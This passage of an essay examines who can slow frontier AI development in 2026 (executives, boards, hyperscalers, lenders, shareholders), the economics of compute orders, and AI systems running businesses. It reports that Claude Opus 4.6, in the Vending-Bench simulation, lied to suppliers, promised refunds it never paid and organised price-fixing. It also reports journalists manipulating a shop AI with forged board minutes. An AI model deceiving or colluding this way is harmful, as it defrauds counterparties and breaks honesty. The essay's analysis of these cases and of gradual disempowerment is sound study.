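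Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gave the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Both can be right, because a rival could gain six weeks on Anthropic's next model while Anthropic's other research continues and makes up nearly all the lost time.

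Amodei also announced an experimental 14-day wait before Anthropic uses each new frontier model for research on improving later ones. He suggested that legislation start with a wait of 60 to 90 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long such waits would delay superintelligence.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
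|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI R&D | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI R&D | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

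These estimates all come from one model, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm them. Lifland also thinks the first figure is slightly too low. The estimated delays are short because researchers waiting for a new model keep using the best one already in service, which is only slightly worse.

Anthropic has also paused general release of new frontier models until it improves its filters against misuse. A release pause has almost the opposite effect to a training pause. It cuts future revenue, because customers can't buy the new model, but the company's researchers can still use it. They may get more chips for a while, since the company needs none to serve the new model to the public.

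Anthropic's revenue losses could grow quickly, since developers on the marketplace that Zhang and colleagues studied soon moved to newer models. But Anthropic's existing models are still on sale, and many business customers switch more slowly. If the pause reduced its third-quarter revenue by a tenth, Anthropic would lose $1.7 billion, or about 2.4% of the commitments that fall due over twelve months. It could therefore afford a pause of a few months. The AI Futures Project's model takes compute growth as given, so it can't show how a much longer release pause would reduce Anthropic's ability to buy chips.

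### Ordering compute before the revenue arrives

A chief executive has much less control over compute that the company has already ordered. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a February 2026 interview, *We are near the end of the exponential*, that Anthropic has to order data centre capacity a year or more before it knows what its revenue will be. Suppose revenue grows tenfold a year and is due to reach $1 trillion a year at the end of 2027. A company that buys $1 trillion of compute a year on that basis goes bankrupt if revenue reaches only $800 billion or the growth arrives a year late.

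Anthropic's later results show how easily this could have happened. If its revenue kept growing at the third-quarter pace of 47% a quarter, its annualized revenue would reach about $467 billion in the last quarter of 2027. Even that would cover less than half of a $1 trillion compute bill.

In a smaller hypothetical case, a laboratory earns $60 billion this year and expects revenue to double in each of the next two years, to $240 billion. It signs contracts for $160 billion of compute in the second year and expects $40 billion of other costs. If 70% of the compute is non-cancellable, as in Anthropic's largest contracts, the laboratory can still choose to cancel the other $48 billion when revenue falls short.

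| Yearly revenue growth | Revenue in the second year | Profit or loss if it keeps all the compute | Profit or loss if it cancels what it can |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | $240 billion | $40 billion profit | Not needed |
| 1.7-fold | $173 billion | $27 billion loss | $21 billion profit |
| 1.5-fold | $135 billion | $65 billion loss | $17 billion loss |
| None | $60 billion | $140 billion loss | $92 billion loss |

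The laboratory needs revenue to grow about 1.83-fold a year to break even. If growth is 1.7-fold, the chief executive has a real choice between spending reserves and cutting compute. The last column assumes that the cancelled chips would all have gone to research, because giving up chips that serve customers would reduce revenue further. If revenue doesn't grow, even the maximum cancellation leaves a loss that would use up a $100 billion reserve in 13 months.

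Ordering too little is also risky. If demand does double twice, a laboratory that prepared for 1.5-fold growth has to turn customers away, and they may not come back. The chief executive has the most control on the day of signing, when information about revenue is weakest. Two years later, the company knows much more about revenue but owes most of the money whatever it decides.

Anthropic's customers have committed to spend far less than Anthropic has. Kahn reports that about 80% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay for what they use. At the end of June, it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come and hundreds of billions of dollars in compute commitments. Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who accept fixed minimum payments over several years. These contracts make a revenue shortfall less likely, but they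 also leave customers less able to slow the company down by spending less.

### Boards and shareholders

A board can replace the chief executive, and Anthropic designed its board to resist pressure from investors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects and removes a majority of the directors. In its prospectus, Anthropic describes the trustees as experts in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The law requires the directors they elect to balance shareholders' interests against the public benefit.

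The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors, through a single special share. People who bought ordinary shares at the November offering can't outvote them on these matters, even if they all agree. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can also overrule the trust.

Shareholders can sell, but a sale moves shares from one investor to another and takes no money out of Anthropic. A lower share price would hurt Anthropic mainly by reducing what it could raise in its next share sale. It may not need one soon, because the roughly $210 billion it held after the offering would cover the next twelve months' commitments three times over without any revenue. It could therefore take years for shareholders' disapproval to reduce the supply of chips.

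The trust could act sooner if its directors wanted a slower pace. To do it well, they would need independent information about the research, because a board usually learns about research from the executives it supervises. They would also need to believe the company could survive slowing down. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the message to investors is that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it closes the self-improvement loop. A director who accepts that will find it hard to vote for a long pause.

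### Hyperscalers and lenders

The hyperscalers physically control most of the chips and could switch them off within hours. But doing so without cause would break their contracts, and they have invested billions in the laboratories. They could more realistically refuse the next contract. Kahn reports that Anthropic has promised at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceX, so if one supplier refused, Anthropic would still have several others.

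Hyperscalers sell Anthropic's models through their marketplaces, so they can see for themselves whether customers are buying. But they compete with each other, and one that refuses to build may lose Anthropic as a tenant to a rival.

Lenders look at whether they will be repaid. Releasing a loan in stages, as in the deal for Google's chips, gives them regular chances to check on the project. But once they have signed, they normally have to keep lending as long as the borrower meets the agreed conditions. Broadcom's promise to cover most of their losses also gives them less reason to examine Anthropic closely. Broadcom has more reason to do so, but it profits from every chip system it supplies.

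| Who decides | What they can stop | How soon research slows | What can continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research managers | Experiments and training runs | Seconds to hours | Rent, deliveries and sales |
| Chief executive | Training programmes, releases and new orders | Days for training, a year or more for new orders | Compute under non-cancellable contracts |
| Board | The chief executive's plans | Weeks or months | Existing contracts |
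| Hyperscalers | New capacity | Usually one to three years | Chips already under contract |
| Lenders | The next loan | Months to two years | Projects with finance in place |
| Shareholders | New share purchases | Possibly years | Anything the reserve can pay for |

People inside the laboratories decided on all the 2026 pauses, and they gave safety or security as the reason. OpenAI lowered its fundraising target that year, but that followed a fall in technology shares. Investors can slow AI development without meaning to, and can keep funding it while researchers are alarmed.

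### AI systems that run a shop

Whether people keep making these decisions depends partly on how well AI can make them. Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs began with much simpler decisions than whether to lease a data centre. In their 2025 experiment, *Project Vend*, a Claude model ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose stock, searched for suppliers, set prices and answered customers, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work.

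The shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes for less than they cost, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and passed up an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. It misjudged easy cases and was far too accommodating.

In the second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025, newer models had better tools for tracking costs and customers. The shop expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare. Anthropic also added an AI chief executive to supervise the AI shopkeeper. The chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. An AI supervisor can approve decisions without scrutiny as readily as a person can, especially if it shares the shopkeeper's weaknesses.

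Reporters at the Wall Street Journal then tested a version of the shop in their newsroom. They persuaded the system to give away its stock, partly by showing it forged board minutes, and the shop ended up more than $1,000 in debt. The system received outside information but couldn't reliably tell what was genuine. Someone negotiating with an AI system over a billion-dollar lease would have a much stronger motive to deceive it.

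Andon Labs also built Vending-Bench, a simulation that anyone can repeat with a new model. In the first version, which Backlund and Petersson introduced in 2025, a model starts with $500, pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine, orders goods by email and sets prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200, compared with $844 for a person who tried it once. Results varied widely between runs, and every model had some runs in which it lost track of deliveries or gave up on the business.

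The second version, from November 2025, lasts a simulated year and includes suppliers who overcharge or go out of business. Gemini 3 Pro finished with an average of about $5,500, and in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy could earn around $63,000. Both models are now several generations old, so AI can now do at least this well.

Opus 4.6 got its result partly by promising refunds it never paid and lying to suppliers to get lower prices. In a version with competing machines, it also organised price-fixing. A laboratory that judged a purchasing system only by profit would have rewarded this misconduct. It would also struggle to learn from mistakes as quickly as the simulation allows, because it may wait two years to find out whether it ordered too many chips, while a vending machine's owner sees sales every day.

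### AI in corporate finance and investment

AI already does much of the analysis that comes before a financial decision. The Finance Agent benchmark, which Vals AI introduced in 2025, tests models on questions a junior analyst might have to answer from company filings. The best model at launch answered about 47% correctly, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 61% in February 2026. A person can check such answers, but a manager who lets AI prepare every figure gradually loses an independent source of information.

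Evidence on how well AI chooses investments is mixed. *The Shadow Price of "Public" Information* (DeHaan, Lee and colleagues, 2025) simulated an AI analyst that adjusted American mutual funds' holdings between 1990 and 2020 using only public information. It would have beaten 93% of the funds' managers, though its advantage would shrink if many funds used the same method. In the autumn of 2025, the company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrency. Two made a profit and four lost heavily, including GPT-5, which lost more than 60%. The contest lasted only about two weeks in a volatile market, so the results mostly reflect luck and appetite for risk.

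AI is also being used in shareholder voting. In January 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that JPMorgan's asset management business would stop using outside advisers on how to vote its clients' American shares and would analyse the votes with an in-house AI system instead. Fund managers had relied on advisers because they oversee thousands of company meetings and can't study them all. The change matters for control because the managers now depend on an AI system for the information they would need to disagree with it.

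Ordering compute for a leading laboratory is still harder to hand over to AI than stock picking. There are few past orders to learn from, each one depends on negotiations between a handful of companies, and a mistake can bankrupt the buyer. AI can prepare the forecasts, compare suppliers and draft the contract well before a board would let it sign. Once it does this work, the board might be approving a decision it had little part in making.

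Some spending on AI may already happen without a person choosing each purchase. When a business pays by the token and lets a coding agent work all night, the agent's choices affect how much the business spends. People still set the budget and can lower it next month, but by then the laboratory has received the extra revenue.

### Competition and the power to refuse

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of the economy without any AI system seizing it. Economies have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people to work, buy things and make decisions. As AI takes over these roles, companies that use it should beat companies that don't. Managers then hand over more decisions because their competitors have, and the people who object have less money and influence to change course.

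Suppose one fund lets an AI system commit money within minutes, while another has a human committee that takes two weeks. If the AI system chooses at least as well as the committee, the first fund gets the best deals. The second fund can speed up by reducing the committee's review to a quick signature, and it can still tell its clients that people make all the decisions.

The opposing view is that investors remain a check because the money belongs to people who want it back. They can delegate a decision and keep the power to reverse it. A lender can let AI assess a loan and still refuse to lend. For decades, savers have let formulas choose their shares through index funds, which buy every company in a list, and have kept the right to withdraw.

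Competition may also move capital to AI-run funds slowly. If half of all investment money is in AI-run funds that earn 9% a year and half is in human-run funds that earn 7%, the AI-run share rises to only about 64% after 30 years. It rises much faster if clients move their savings to whichever fund did best last year, as they often do. How quickly people lose control therefore depends more on clients' choices than on the difference in returns.

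The events of 2026 support parts of both views. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and that slowing the whole industry would require companies and governments to coordinate. He has also written that Anthropic gave up revenue many times for its mission. He is well placed to know this, but he has an interest in saying it. Anthropic then delayed its next model without waiting for its rivals. It was able to hold back despite competition, but the delay lasted weeks rather than years, and the company had plenty of cash at the time.

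A harder test would come if a laboratory had to refuse something it needed to stay in business. It might have a dangerous but very profitable model, rent due on $100 billion of chips, and a rival about to release a similar product. Investors are good at refusing to fund things that lose money, but they would not necessarily help stop a profitable model. Pausing would require managers who understood the danger, a board willing to accept the loss, and enough cash or government support to keep paying for idle chips.
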